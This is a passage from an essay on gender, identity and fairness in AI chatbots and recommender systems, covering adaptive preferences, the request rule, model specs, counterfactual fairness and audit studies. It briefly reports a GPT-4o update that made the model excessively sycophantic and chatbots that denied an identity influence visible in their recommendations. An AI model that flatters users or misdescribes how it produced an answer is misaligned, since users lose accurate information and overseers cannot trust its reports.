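Other evidence suggests that people's surroundings shape their preferences. In experiments that Sapna Cheryan and colleagues published in 2009, women who sat in a room with *Star Trek* posters and video games showed less interest in computer science than men did. When the team replaced these with neutral objects such as nature posters, women's interest rose to about the men's level. Women's share of US computer science degrees also fell from about 37% in the mid-1980s to below 20% around 2010, far too fast for a biological change to explain.

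The sharpest dispute is over the "gender-equality paradox". In 2018 the psychologists Gijsbert Stoet and David Geary reported that women were less well represented among science and technology graduates in countries with more gender equality. One explanation is that women in richer, more equal countries face less economic pressure and can follow their own interests. If so, a gap in degree choices could be a sign of freedom.

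Sarah Richardson and colleagues challenged the finding in 2020, after failing to reproduce it from the published description. Stoet and Geary issued a correction explaining that they had compared the rates at which women and men graduated in these subjects, rather than using women's share of the graduates. Richardson's team also showed that the result depended on the index of gender equality used. Stoet and Geary defended their measure and their conclusion. In the same year, Thomas Breda and colleagues reported that the stereotype linking maths with boys was stronger in more equal and more developed countries, and that this could account for the paradox. If they are right, we can't use Norway or Finland to learn what women choose when stereotypes are absent.

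None of this gives designers a numerical target. They have no good grounds for assuming that women and men would choose computer science equally often in a fair world, or for treating today's gap as natural.

### What writers on AI propose

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the common practice of designing AI systems to match users' preferences. Most methods assume that preferences stay the same over time and are independent of other people's preferences and social norms. Designers could instead serve the preferences users would have if better informed, which would help a student who doesn't know what engineers do. The paper argues that this approach can't deal with preferences that have adapted to an oppressive environment, since the new preferences may be no more informed or rational than the old ones. Without appealing to other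 values, a designer can't tell which set the system should follow.

They suggest that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet a shared standard of good assistance. It would admit uncertainty about what the user wants and avoid carrying preferences from one context to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it would help the user make an informed decision and stay neutral about which option is best. So a chatbot that remembered months of conversations about babysitting wouldn't treat them as evidence of which degree the student would prefer. It could tell her what computer science involves, including that it needn't mean working alone, and leave the decision to her.

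In *Inclusive Ethical Design for Recommender Systems*, Leavy (2022) argues that recommenders influence how a society understands gender, so a feminist approach to design calls for "an activist stance". For example, designers could curate training data to capture what the computer scientist Virginia Dignum called "the world as it should be", so that systems don't learn historical injustice from it. Leavy is most concerned about adolescents, because a recommender might change their interests to keep them watching, in ways that neither their parents nor the designers foresee.

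Somebody has to decide how the world should be, and Leavy herself cites a report that AI systems are most likely to capture the values of straight, white, college-educated men at a few large technology companies. Asking these men to curate the data would give them more influence over gender norms. Leavy proposes bringing adolescents into the design process, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards. Both proposals are reasonable, but they won't produce agreement about gender, because parents, teenagers and companies are likely to want different things.

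Nussbaum offers a check on whoever decides. She rejects both the view that all existing preferences are equally good guides to policy and the view, which she calls platonism, that they are irrelevant. She thinks the women's gladness afterwards counts in favour of the programme in Andhra Pradesh. A platform could likewise ask users who tried an unfamiliar subject whether they were pleased to have seen it. It would need to interpret the answers carefully, because people tend to value what they have chosen, even when a designer encouraged the choice.

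### Three remedies

A system can resist a preference shaped by stereotypes in ways that range from adding a suggestion to working against the user. In the invented example below, a girl has liked ten videos about careers, seven on caring professions and three on technical ones. The recommender has ten slots to fill.

| Approach | Caring | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise predicted clicks | 9 | 1 |
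| Widen the options | 9 | 1, plus 2 labelled extras |
| Decline to amplify | 7 | 3 |
| Steer away | 4 | 6 |

**Widening the options** takes nothing away from her, and nobody has to judge whether her preferences are defective. There is some reason to think it can work. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made videos with the Indian women's organisation SEWA. Datania said in 1992 that when poor women saw women like themselves employed as health workers on video, they gained the confidence to learn the work too. This is one participant's testimony, but it suggests that who appears in the extra videos may matter as much as what the videos are about. To avoid singling girls out, the system could offer extra videos to everyone, so that a boy who watches programming videos also sees something about nursing.

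**Declining to amplify** means keeping recommendations in the same proportions as her own history, which is called calibration, rather than exaggerating them. This replaces two of the videos she was most likely to click on, so she may lose something. How much real recommenders exaggerate is an empirical question. Calibration has the advantage of requiring neither her gender nor a theory of justice. However, her history may already reflect what earlier recommendations showed her, and calibration would preserve that pattern indefinitely. It also does nothing for a girl who has never liked a technical video because she has never seen one. Debiasing methods, which reduce the influence of group membership on recommendations, can do no more than calibration or can amount to steering, depending on how strongly designers apply them.

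**Steering away** means recommending mostly what she has shown less interest in, on the theory that her interests are mistaken or that society would be better if she had others. The justification is weak for degree subjects. Designers can't tell which girls would have preferred engineering, Nussbaum's and Khader's tests don't rule out a preference for psychology, and other women's interests don't entitle a platform to redirect her.

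Intervention is easier to defend in cases like that of Benson's student. If a girl's feed fills with extreme dieting videos because she watches them to the end, the preference endangers her health, it formed under norms that tie a woman's worth to her looks, and she might well abandon it in better surroundings. Her case then plausibly meets all three parts of Khader's test, and a platform that showed her fewer of those videos would have a good answer to the charge of paternalism, particularly if she were fourteen.

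## The case for using identity only when the user asks

Suppose the woman who wants advice on what to study could send a chatbot any of three messages. In the first, she only asks the question, from an account named Maria. In the second, she also mentions that she has volunteered at a girls' youth club for two years. In the third, she asks the question and adds "keep in mind that I'm a woman". The chatbot could work out her gender in each case, but only in the third has she asked it to take her gender into account.

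On the third position, a system may adapt its answer to the user's identity when the user makes a request like this, but not when it has only inferred that identity from a name, voice, dialect or hobby. The rule covers only identity, so if she writes that she wants to work with people, the chatbot should use that, as it would for the man, even if social expectations helped form the wish. Supporters therefore agree with the first position about stated preferences. Like supporters of the second position, they object to stereotyping, but they apply that objection to the system's assumptions, so nobody has to find out where her preference came from.

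### What a request communicates

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) bases this rule on pragmatics, the study of how people convey more than their words literally mean. Its example is a high-school student who asks a chatbot which universities to consider. In one version the student says they are Black, and in another they only mention volunteering with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities.

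The paper makes this argument briefly, and an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice helps to develop it. Grice argued that people in a conversation expect each other's remarks to be relevant to its purpose. "Keep in mind, I am Black", a phrase from the paper's test prompts, would be pointless unless the speaker wanted it to affect the answer, so someone who ignored it would have misunderstood the request. The volunteer work would be relevant anyway because admissions officers care about it, so a listener can make sense of it without thinking about race. Dialect is even less like a request, since people may use it whatever they are asking for.

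A system that tailors its list of universities to the student volunteer's race guesses both that the student is Black and that they want their race considered. Suppose 80% of the students who mention the organisation are Black, and half of those want universities chosen with their race in mind. The system would usually be right about a student's race, but a tailored list would suit only 40% of these students.

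Users can also correct a mistakenly general answer more easily than a mistakenly tailored one. A student who wanted historically Black colleges and got a general list can ask again, but a student who got the tailored list may never learn that a different one was possible.

Kantharuban and colleagues think race is an especially dangerous basis for guessing where people want to live, because redlining long excluded minority residents from many parts of American cities. They also point out that the guess about identity may be wrong, since people of any race can enjoy Japanese films or Mexican food. But they don't want chatbots to ignore race altogether, because that would deny some users the help they asked for. In their audit, chatbots adapted most strongly to explicit statements but also adapted to implicit cues.

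### Telling users when identity mattered

Kantharuban and colleagues also want chatbots to disclose when a user's identity influenced an answer, even if the user asked for personalization. Users should be able to tell when a system has inferred their identity, and to control how and when it uses the inference. Control is of little use without disclosure, because users can't object to assumptions they don't know about. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly explains that the company publishes its rules because people need to understand why AI treats them as it does to challenge unfair treatment.

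A chatbot can disclose an intended influence in one sentence, such as "I included two women's colleges because you asked me to consider your gender." Unintended influence is harder to report. If the woman asks whether her gender affected the list, the chatbot generates a new answer, which may not describe how it produced the list. The chatbots in the audit often denied an influence that was visible in their recommendations.

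The company can report the inputs more reliably, because it can record which saved notes and old chats the system gave the model. If it listed them beside the answer, the woman would see that notes about babysitting were included, but not how much they affected the answer. The list wouldn't help with dialect, because dialect is part of the question itself.

Recommenders need a different kind of explanation. Brown considers "users like you have engaged with similar content" worthless unless the platform explains what "like you" means. For Farah, the progressive Muslim whose feed filled with conservative content, "like you" could mean people who click on the same posts, which would tell her something about herself, or people who live nearby, which would not.

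### Preferences about preferences

Asking users can also help with preferences that aren't explicitly about identity. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) starts from the problem that a recommender can improve its predictions by making its users more predictable. Technical solutions that researchers have proposed include serving the preferences a user would have had if she had never used the system, and penalising a recommender for changing her preferences in ways that random recommendations would not.

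Ashton and Franklin object that some users welcome the change. Suppose a girl comes to enjoy maths puzzles because a recommender kept offering them. The first solution would have the system go on serving her old tastes, and the second might penalise it for helping her to acquire the new one. Causal analysis can establish that the recommender changed her, but not whether she minds. For that, the system has to learn her meta-preferences. Their classification, applied here to a student, has four cases:

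| Her preference | She is glad of it | She wishes she felt otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| She likes videos about caring work | Righteous pleasure | Guilty pleasure |
| She dislikes maths | Righteous hatred | Guilty hatred |

Clicks look the same across each row, but the student who wishes she liked maths has given the recommender a reason to offer her some. A guilty pleasure is a less certain guide to what to recommend, because people don't always want to lose it. Ashton and Franklin therefore distinguish how people feel about a present taste from what they want to like in future. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care how their tastes change, and may welcome learning but resent manipulation.

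One proposal is that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. The system would then have to predict how a video will affect someone's tastes, which is much harder than predicting whether they will click on it.

Brown's account of authenticity explains why asking matters and why it may not be enough. One dimension of authenticity is volitional alignment, an idea he takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which means acting on desires one endorses on reflection. Another is self-understanding, without which people can't know what those desires are. A recommender can't collect meta-preferences that users haven't formed yet. The unhappy lawyer in Brown's example might not realise that she wants to paint until a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself as a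 lawyer.

Streaming recommendations helped the journalist Ellie House realise she was bisexual, and her experience is difficult for the third position to accommodate. She hadn't asked Spotify for a "sapphic" playlist, and might never have seen it if she had controlled her feeds more tightly. Brown suggests telling users about such a pattern and asking whether they want more of the same. That restores their choice, but a message about sexuality on a shared family screen could reveal something a teenager has told nobody. With careers, the system needn't mention identity. It can tell a girl that she mostly watches videos about caring professions and ask whether she would like to see others.

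### What developers prescribe

Companies around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on writing them. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, had a rule against showing preference "based on demographic details or protected traits" when helping users make decisions, unless the law or the context required it (OpenAI, 2025). In its example, Mike and Maria submit the same proof of Pythagoras' theorem and must get the same score. The rule had the highest level of authority, so a user's personalisation settings couldn't override it.

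OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Spec on October 29, 2026. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes in detail its section on using memories, past chats and other context. Under this section, the model should not use context "merely because it is available", and should weigh the benefit against risks such as misreading it. It should distinguish what users said from what it inferred, and not treat a single request as a lasting preference. When something is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask. If users ask how it used context, it should answer fully and accurately.

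Under the 2025 fairness rule, the two students should get the same suggestions if their messages differ only in name or gender. If the woman's saved notes record months of babysitting and dance, the 2026 rules don't forbid the chatbot from using them, but they are weak evidence about which degree would suit her. The chatbot would do better to ask whether she'd want to work with children.

If she has said she wants to work with people, the chatbot should start from that. It could mention that many computing jobs involve working with people, but it should not assume that she would choose computer science if she thought about it longer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the model should help users reflect without treating its prediction of their eventual decision "as a decision the user has already made". The man should get the same help if he says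 the same thing.

OpenAI's rules therefore only partly overlap with the third position. They allow the model to use context without being asked, provided the benefit is worth the risk. Mowshowitz summarises them as an instruction to work such information in silently or naturally where possible, whereas Kantharuban and colleagues would want the model to disclose any influence of identity without being asked. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. KIberblick's example of an agent that checks with the user before paying a bill with changed bank details has an obvious answer, but the babysitting notes are a harder case.

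Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's judgment of what a good adviser would do for the two students, and gives outsiders fewer specific rules to test its answer against.

Neither approach guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, even though the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy.

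### Mentions that aren't requests

A student might write, "I'm a girl in my last year of school and I like maths. What should I study?" She may want advice for girls, or she may just be introducing herself. Grice's idea that people mention things for a purpose doesn't settle which, because introducing yourself is also a purpose. Kantharuban and colleagues accept that systems will often have difficulty detecting whether a user wants personalisation.

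The chatbot could ask users whether to take their identity into account, but they would soon tire of being asked every time they mentioned themselves. In most cases, it could instead answer the general question and offer to look for programmes that support women in maths. It would then use the user's gender only if she asked it to.

Even when a user asks a system to consider their identity, it shouldn't apply stereotypes about their group. A student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" may want a historically Black college, a scholarship, or a town where they will feel safe. The system can help with any of these without guessing what Black students like to study. Yet when users stated their race, the chatbots in the audit tended to emphasise STEM programmes for Asian users and agricultural ones for Black users.

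Other cases suggest that the rule is too strict. A woman who mentions that she is pregnant and then asks for a dinner recipe hasn't asked the chatbot to consider her pregnancy, but it should still leave out unpasteurised cheese. Defenders can reply that pregnancy changes which foods are safe for her regardless of her tastes, whereas being a woman doesn't make psychology a better subject for her. The rule is much more convincing for guesses about what members of a group like or are good at than for facts that directly affect whether an answer is safe or correct.

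### Users who don't fit the default

Leaving identity out doesn't make an answer neutral. Kantharuban and colleagues found that chatbots gave White users similar recommendations whether or not those users mentioned their race, and that these resembled the recommendations for users who revealed nothing. Non-White users had to disclose more to get personalised answers. Requiring everyone to ask therefore creates extra work for some groups and almost none for others.

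Disclosure has other drawbacks. The chatbot may save what the user reveals, and a user who states their race may get a more stereotyped answer. A student who has never heard of historically Black colleges also can't ask for them, which weakens the earlier argument that a general list is easy to correct.

The paper measured alignment by the share of residents or students who belonged to the user's racial group. This shows whose racial group the default list matches, but not how well the list serves each user. For example, a Black student may care more about cost or the quality of the physics department and be happy with the default list.

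One remedy is to change the default for everyone. A chatbot could include a historically Black college in every student's list, explain what such colleges offer, and let the student decide, so nobody would have to reveal their race. But a list of five universities can't represent every group, so someone still has to choose which groups to include. OpenAI has acknowledged that a model's defaults are powerful, and it consulted more than 1,000 people around the world about them. Consultation can expose a bad default, but if the company follows the majority, people who already fit the default may confirm it.

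### Meta-preferences shaped by stereotypes

The student who is glad that she isn't "a maths person" falls under "righteous hatred" in Ashton and Franklin's table. A recommender that respects her meta-preference won't try to change her attitude to maths, even if that meta-preference came from a stereotype. Ashton and Franklin note that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but a belief learned in early childhood can be stable too. They also admit that a recommender might manipulate users' meta-preferences and then use them to justify its later actions.

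Supporters can reply that they claim users should decide, not that users' decisions will be free of social influence. Designers have absorbed stereotypes too. A platform can still ask in a way that helps users think, for instance by describing what a subject involves before asking whether they want to see more of it, and by asking again a year later.

These replies are reasonable for an adult choosing a degree. They will not satisfy people who think a user's contentment with stereotyped recommendations is part of the harm, because the third position does nothing for a user who never wants anything to change.

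### Feeds that never ask

The request rule suits chatbots because their users write requests, but a video feed mostly receives clicks and viewing times. The recommender in the toy table had no gender cue to ignore, yet its suggestions still followed gender. In 2018, some Black Netflix users reported that the service seemed to choose films for them by race. Brown attributes this to patterns the recommender found when it was optimized to engage viewers. A ban on unrequested uses of race wouldn't have helped Netflix's engineers identify which patterns to remove.

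A platform also cannot treat continued use as permission. Varshney argues that people rarely give recommenders informed consent, because services often offer take-it-or-leave-it terms.

User controls can partly make up for the lack of conversation in a feed. Ashton and Franklin suggest showing people the preferences the system has inferred, so that someone who watched a few 1970s musicals can explain that it was a passing interest. A girl could correct a profile that lists only caring professions. Brown discusses "middleware", independent services that users could connect to their accounts to rank their feeds differently. Brown also discusses recommenders that users could instruct in ordinary language. These would apply the request rule directly to feeds, because a user could type "show me women who work in engineering".

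Many people ignore the controls they have, often because they see no value in them. Brown points out that this evidence comes from buttons such as "see fewer posts like this", so a recommender that users can talk to might do better. Varshney proposes measuring how well recommenders respect autonomy with an existing psychological questionnaire, which covers whether people act in line with their values, take an interest in their own experience and resist outside control. Platforms could use it to check whether a new control affects users' autonomy. But a user who has fully accepted a stereotype might also report acting on her own values.

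Some users will never use any of the controls a platform adds, but it still has to show them something. The request rule bars designers from using a stated gender or race unless the user asks, but it leaves open whether they should follow a girl's clicks on videos about caring work or add something she hasn't tried.

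## How to tell adaptation from stereotyping

An auditor can separate the effect of a user's gender from the effect of her interests by inventing users who differ in one respect at a time. In the made-up results below, three such users each asked a chatbot many times what to study, and the auditor counted how often it recommended engineering.

| User | Interests | Engineering's share of suggestions |
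|---|---|---|
| Ben | Typically male | 40% |
| Anna | Typically male | 34% |
| Clara | Typically female | 10% |

Clara gets 30 percentage points less engineering than Ben. Anna has the same preferences as Ben but gets 6 points less, which is the direct effect of identity. Anna and Clara are both women and differ only in their preferences, so the 24-point gap between them is the effect through preferences.

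$$\underbrace{40 - 10}_{\text{whole gap: } 30} = \underbrace{(40 - 34)}_{\text{direct effect: } 6} + \underbrace{(34 - 10)}_{\text{through preferences: } 24}$$

None of the three positions justifies the 6 points, unless Anna asked the chatbot to take her gender into account. Her list fits her interests less well than Ben's fits his, so people who want systems to serve users' preferences should object as much as people who worry about stereotypes. The positions differ on the 24 points. People who favour serving existing preferences see them as the chatbot working as it should. People who want systems to resist stereotypes think some of them may result from the stereotype, since it may have shaped what Clara likes. Supporters of the request rule can accept them if Clara stated her interests and the chatbot didn't guess them.

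The auditor should also test David, a man with typically female interests. If he gets 12%, gender makes a difference of only 2 points among users with those interests, and interests make a difference of 28 points among men. This split also adds up to 30, and neither split is more correct. They differ because this chatbot withholds engineering mainly from the women who would like it. An auditor who tested only Clara and David would miss this pattern.

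### Equal rates for each group

The simplest formal test is demographic parity, under which a system must give an outcome equally often to each group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, write it as

$$P(\hat{Y} \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y} \mid A = 1)$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the system's output and $A$ is the user's group. If all the men had Ben's interests and all the women had Clara's, the chatbot could achieve parity by making engineering 25% of everyone's suggestions. Clara would then see two and a half times as much of a subject she has shown little interest in, and Ben would see much less of one he likes. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, add that parity can require a system to treat very similar people differently because of their group, which the law sometimes forbids.

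Equal rates can also hide a direct effect of gender. Suppose the women on a website are more interested in engineering than the men, and a man with their interests would get engineering recommendations at a rate of 46%. If the system subtracts 6 percentage points for being a woman, women and men both end up at 40%, which satisfies parity even though the system penalizes every woman for her gender.

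### The same person with a different gender

Kusner and colleagues proposed a test that looks at individuals. A system is counterfactually fair if it would have given a person the same output had she belonged to a different group:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid x, a)$$

Here $a$ is the person's actual group, $a'$ is any other group, and the subscript on $\hat{Y}$ marks the group used in the calculation. The system knows $x$ about her, $y$ is any possible output, and $U$ stands for background factors that her group didn't cause. The analyst first infers Clara's background factors from everything known about her. The analyst then changes her gender in a causal model and recalculates everything that depends on gender, including her interests. Finally, the analyst compares the two outputs.

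A matched audit changes only the gender in the prompt, to test what the chatbot would tell Clara if it thought she were a man. Counterfactual fairness involves a much bigger change, because it depends on what the chatbot would tell her if she had been a boy, with a boy's upbringing. If that upbringing would have given her Ben's interests, all 30 points count against the system, including the 24 that came from things she really likes. Kusner and colleagues prove that a system is counterfactually fair if it uses only information that the protected attribute didn't influence. Few of a student's interests would meet that condition.

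The system can still use the part of an interest that gender doesn't explain. Suppose men rate programming 7 out of 10 on average and women rate it 4, and gender causes the whole difference. A woman who rates it 6 is 2 points above the average for women, so the system should treat her like a man who rates it 9. A man who rates it 6 is below the average for men, so he would see less engineering than she does. A counterfactually fair system therefore needs both users' gender, and it would fail a matched audit that compared a woman and a man with the same ratings.

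Leaving gender out can therefore make a system less fair by this definition. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do people of a certain race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the car's colour will overcharge people of that race, but one that also knows the driver's race can correct for this.

In the programming example, if women's and men's ratings vary equally around their group averages, both groups will see the same amount of engineering overall. Counterfactual fairness then gives the same result as demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that the two are basically equivalent in general and suggests aiming instead to preserve the order of individuals within each group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other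 Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence. Kusner and colleagues had already shown that counterfactual fairness implies parity under certain conditions, such as when the analyst can work out the background factors exactly.

Either way, someone has to say what Clara would have liked if she had been a boy. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the definition means nothing until the analyst chooses which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to ours. Loftus and colleagues concede that such calculations generally rest on assumptions that no data can test. Even a perfect experiment could show only how gender affects people on average, not what a particular woman would have wanted.

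### Fair and unfair paths

Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness both treat Clara's interests as contamination. A matched audit ignores the question by holding interests fixed. Path-specific counterfactual fairness lets the analyst decide. The analyst draws the routes by which identity can affect the output, labels each one fair or unfair, and then asks what would happen if the person's identity changed along the unfair routes only. Two routes matter here:

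- gender → suggestions
- gender → interests → suggestions

If only the direct route is unfair, the chatbot must remove the 6 points and may keep the other 24. If both routes are unfair, it must remove all 30.

Researchers usually explain the idea with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 the university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Individual departments admitted women and men at about the same rate, but a larger share of the women had applied to the most selective departments. Gender affected admission through applicants' choice of department, as it affects Clara's suggestions through her interests.

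*A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (Chiappa and Isaac, 2019) shows that rejecting more women because of the departments they applied to can be fair or unfair. It may be fair with respect to the college's responsibilities but unfair with respect to society's, if women were discouraged from applying to less selective departments. The college would also be at fault if it lowered admission rates in departments because women chose them. A recommender could do something similar by showing people interested in nursing only the worst-paid jobs, and an audit that counted only how often each subject came up would not detect it.

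*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) and *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), written by the same four researchers, judge the same Berkeley admissions figures differently. The first paper calls the higher rejection rate for women acceptable if applicants controlled their choice of course, on the grounds that free will overrides the cultural conditions behind that choice. The second says that applicants have some agency but do not choose free of outside influences, and that the outcome can still be judged unfair. It quotes the original Berkeley study, which said that "women are shunted by their socialisation and education" towards more crowded and less well funded fields. *Fair Enough?* (2023) makes the general point that a causal diagram can show the route by which a gap arises but not whether that route is fair.

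Adaptation is harder to tell from stereotyping in recommenders because nobody can observe why a user liked something. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) built a model meant to separate the fair influences of a user's identity from the unfair ones. It describes each user with two sets of numbers, one for each kind of influence, and makes recommendations from the fair set alone. As an example of a fair influence, they say that culture affects which tableware people are used to, so an online shop may recommend chopsticks to East Asian users. They count every other influence as unfair unless something justifies it, including habits that users formed because an earlier recommender kept showing them certain items.

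The model needs examples of unfair recommendations to learn from. In a test with data modelled on LinkedIn's job adverts, Zhu and colleagues used adverts that people had dismissed. They compared three ways of handling age, gender and education:

| Method | Recall of jobs users engaged with | Hit rate for dismissed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Use them freely | 0.206 | 0.072 |
| Block all their influence | 0.157 | 0.059 |
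| Block only the unfair paths | 0.202 | 0.065 |

Blocking only the paths that the model had learned to classify as unfair kept almost all the accuracy. It reduced dismissed adverts a little over half as much as full blocking did.

A dismissal is weak evidence of unfairness, though, because the job may simply have been too far away. A woman who has come to believe that engineering isn't for women might dismiss every engineering advert, and the model could then classify showing engineering jobs to women as unfair. Letting users supply the labels doesn't avoid the argument about stereotype-shaped preferences, because those preferences also affect what users object to.

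### Scoring stereotyping and personalisation separately

Judging the direct effect also requires deciding whether the user wanted it. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) started from the rule that a system should adapt to identity only on request, and built a test, BASIS-Bench, around it. They tested eight models that take speech and answer in text. Speech makes the problem harder because users can leave their gender out of a typed message but not out of their voice.

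The stereotyping test plays a recording and asks the model to choose how the speaker would continue. One option fits a stereotype about the speaker's gender or age, and another goes against it. The model gets no instruction to consider who is speaking. A score of 100 means it chose the two kinds of option equally often, and 0 means it always chose the same kind. The researchers built the test from an existing dataset but removed many items, either because they mixed age and gender stereotypes or because the preference was a reasonable guess for the age group, such as a child enjoying a playground.

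In the personalisation test, the model is told to adapt to the speaker's voice. For gender, it chooses between answers such as men's and women's versions of the same razor, or health advice for men and for women. For age, it explains something playfully to a child or technically to an adult. A model that ignored the speaker would score about 50%. The table gives each model's averages when the voice was its only clue to the speaker's gender or age.

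| Model | Gender: balance | Gender: personalisation | Age: balance | Age: personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 92 | 53% | 90 | 50% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 88 | 53% | 89 | 50% |
| Voxtral | 87 | 51% | 98 | 51% |
| Step-Audio2 | 87 | 50% | 95 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 81 | 54% | 90 | 55% |
| MOSS-Audio | 75 | 68% | 79 | 57% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 74 | 61% | 92 | 57% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 73 | 73% | 88 | 58% |

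For gender, the models that stereotyped less also personalised less. The four most balanced models were barely better than chance at adapting when asked. The pattern was weaker for age.

The balance score is a flawed measure of stereotyping, because a model can lose points for a fixed leaning that has nothing to do with the speaker. Qwen3-Omni chose the stereotypically feminine option for 61% of both female and male voices, so the direct effect of the voice was close to zero. By the same comparison, the direct effect was 1 point or less in four of the eight models. It was largest in MOSS-Audio (about 7 points) and DeSTA2.5 (about 4), which were also the two best at personalising. So the flaw doesn't entirely explain the trade-off, though eight models are too few to say much about how general the trade-off is.

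Ambilduke and colleagues also gave the models a written label for the speaker's gender or age. With the label, most models personalised for gender nearly perfectly, but they also stereotyped more, and the direct effect of gender rose to between 4 and 12 points. The increase was larger for age. Qwen3-Omni chose the stereotyped option for 53% of elderly speakers when it had only their voices, and for 85% when it also had the label.

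A good balance score can therefore mean that a model failed to notice the cue. Voxtral correctly classified only 13% of elderly voices and looked almost perfectly balanced until it was told the speaker's age. Recognising voices better could make such a model both more useful and more prejudiced. This is not inevitable, because a model could score full marks on both tests by using the speaker's identity only on request, though none of the eight did. The scores are weak evidence of how well a model would advise Anna, because the voices were synthetic, the gender categories were binary, and choosing a razor is a very narrow kind of personalisation.

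### When the cue changes the result

An auditor also has to choose how to signal the user's demographic group to the system. Many studies use only one kind of cue, often a name, and treat the result as the system's response to the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether another cue gives the same result.

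The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to three language models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law, and the right answer never depended on race or gender. The researchers signalled race through a first name, African American English, earlier conversations by a real user of that race, or an explicit statement. They signalled gender in the same ways, except for dialect.

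For each prompt, they measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from its answer without a cue. Then they checked whether different cues for the same racial group moved the same answers in the same direction. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Past conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
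| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

Changing the kind of cue that signalled a user's race mattered more than changing the race itself. The correlation was 0.98 between Black and White users whose race was signalled by the same kind of cue, but 0.66 between users of the same race signalled by different kinds of cue.

The gaps between groups were even less stable. In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, one cue showed an advantage for Black users and another showed a disadvantage, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Gender cues conflicted in the same way in eight of the nine combinations. A single cue disagreed with the direction most cues showed 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. The majority could be wrong, so these figures measure disagreement between cues more than error.

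One reason is that the models often missed the cue. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of users who had stated that they were Black, but about 10% from dialect, between 9% and 36% from names, depending on the list, and under 2% from past conversations. An audit that uses only names may find no gap because the model did not infer race from the names.

Cues to a user's identity also carry other information. Dialect changes the wording of the question, and past conversations add length and new topics. OLMo2 never inferred that a user was Black from African American English, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. A speaker may get worse advice whether a model is stereotyping or reacting to wording, but the remedy would differ, since hiding users' race from OLMo2 wouldn't help.

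Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, using seven models and more than 10 million responses. They compared six cues for gender, race and age: a name or an explicit statement, each placed either in the user's message or in the background instructions, and past conversations written by people or by a language model. Answers under different cues correlated strongly, between 0.91 and 0.96, but these figures compare the answers themselves, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes that the cues caused. Most of the variation in answers comes from the questions, since anyone with chest pain should be told to see a doctor. If stating a user's gender lowered every woman's suggested salary by $1,000 and using her name didn't lower it at all, the two sets of answers would still correlate almost perfectly, even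 though only the first would show a gender gap.

The differences between groups varied a great deal with the cue. Of 24 combinations of task and attribute, Weeber and colleagues found significant differences in 1 when a name appeared in the background instructions, in 9 when the cue was a conversation written by a person, and in 20 when users described themselves explicitly in their message. Another cue produced exactly the same differences between groups in only 2 of those 9 combinations.

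The researchers suggest that a model may take an explicit self-description as a sign that the user wants a personalised answer. If so, audits that use "I am a woman" partly measure how models respond to an apparent request, and could overstate the effect on women who never mention their gender. Conversations are more realistic, but they differ in topic and style as well as in who wrote them, which makes it harder to tell what caused a gap.

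### Designing an audit

An audit of the chatbot that advised Anna and Ben needs to test all four combinations of gender and interests. The auditor should state the interests in the prompt so that the chatbot doesn't have to guess them, and keep the request, the rest of the user's history and the model version the same. The auditor should test each combination with several kinds of cue, both with and without a request to take gender into account. With four kinds of cue, that makes 32 versions of the question, and the auditor has to repeat each one many times.

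The comparison should also include a neutral cue, such as a name that women and men share. Weeber and colleagues found that adding a description of the user, whatever the group, lowered models' accuracy on one task by up to 7 points. Comparing "I am a woman" with a prompt with no description would therefore mix the effect of adding a description with the effect of gender.
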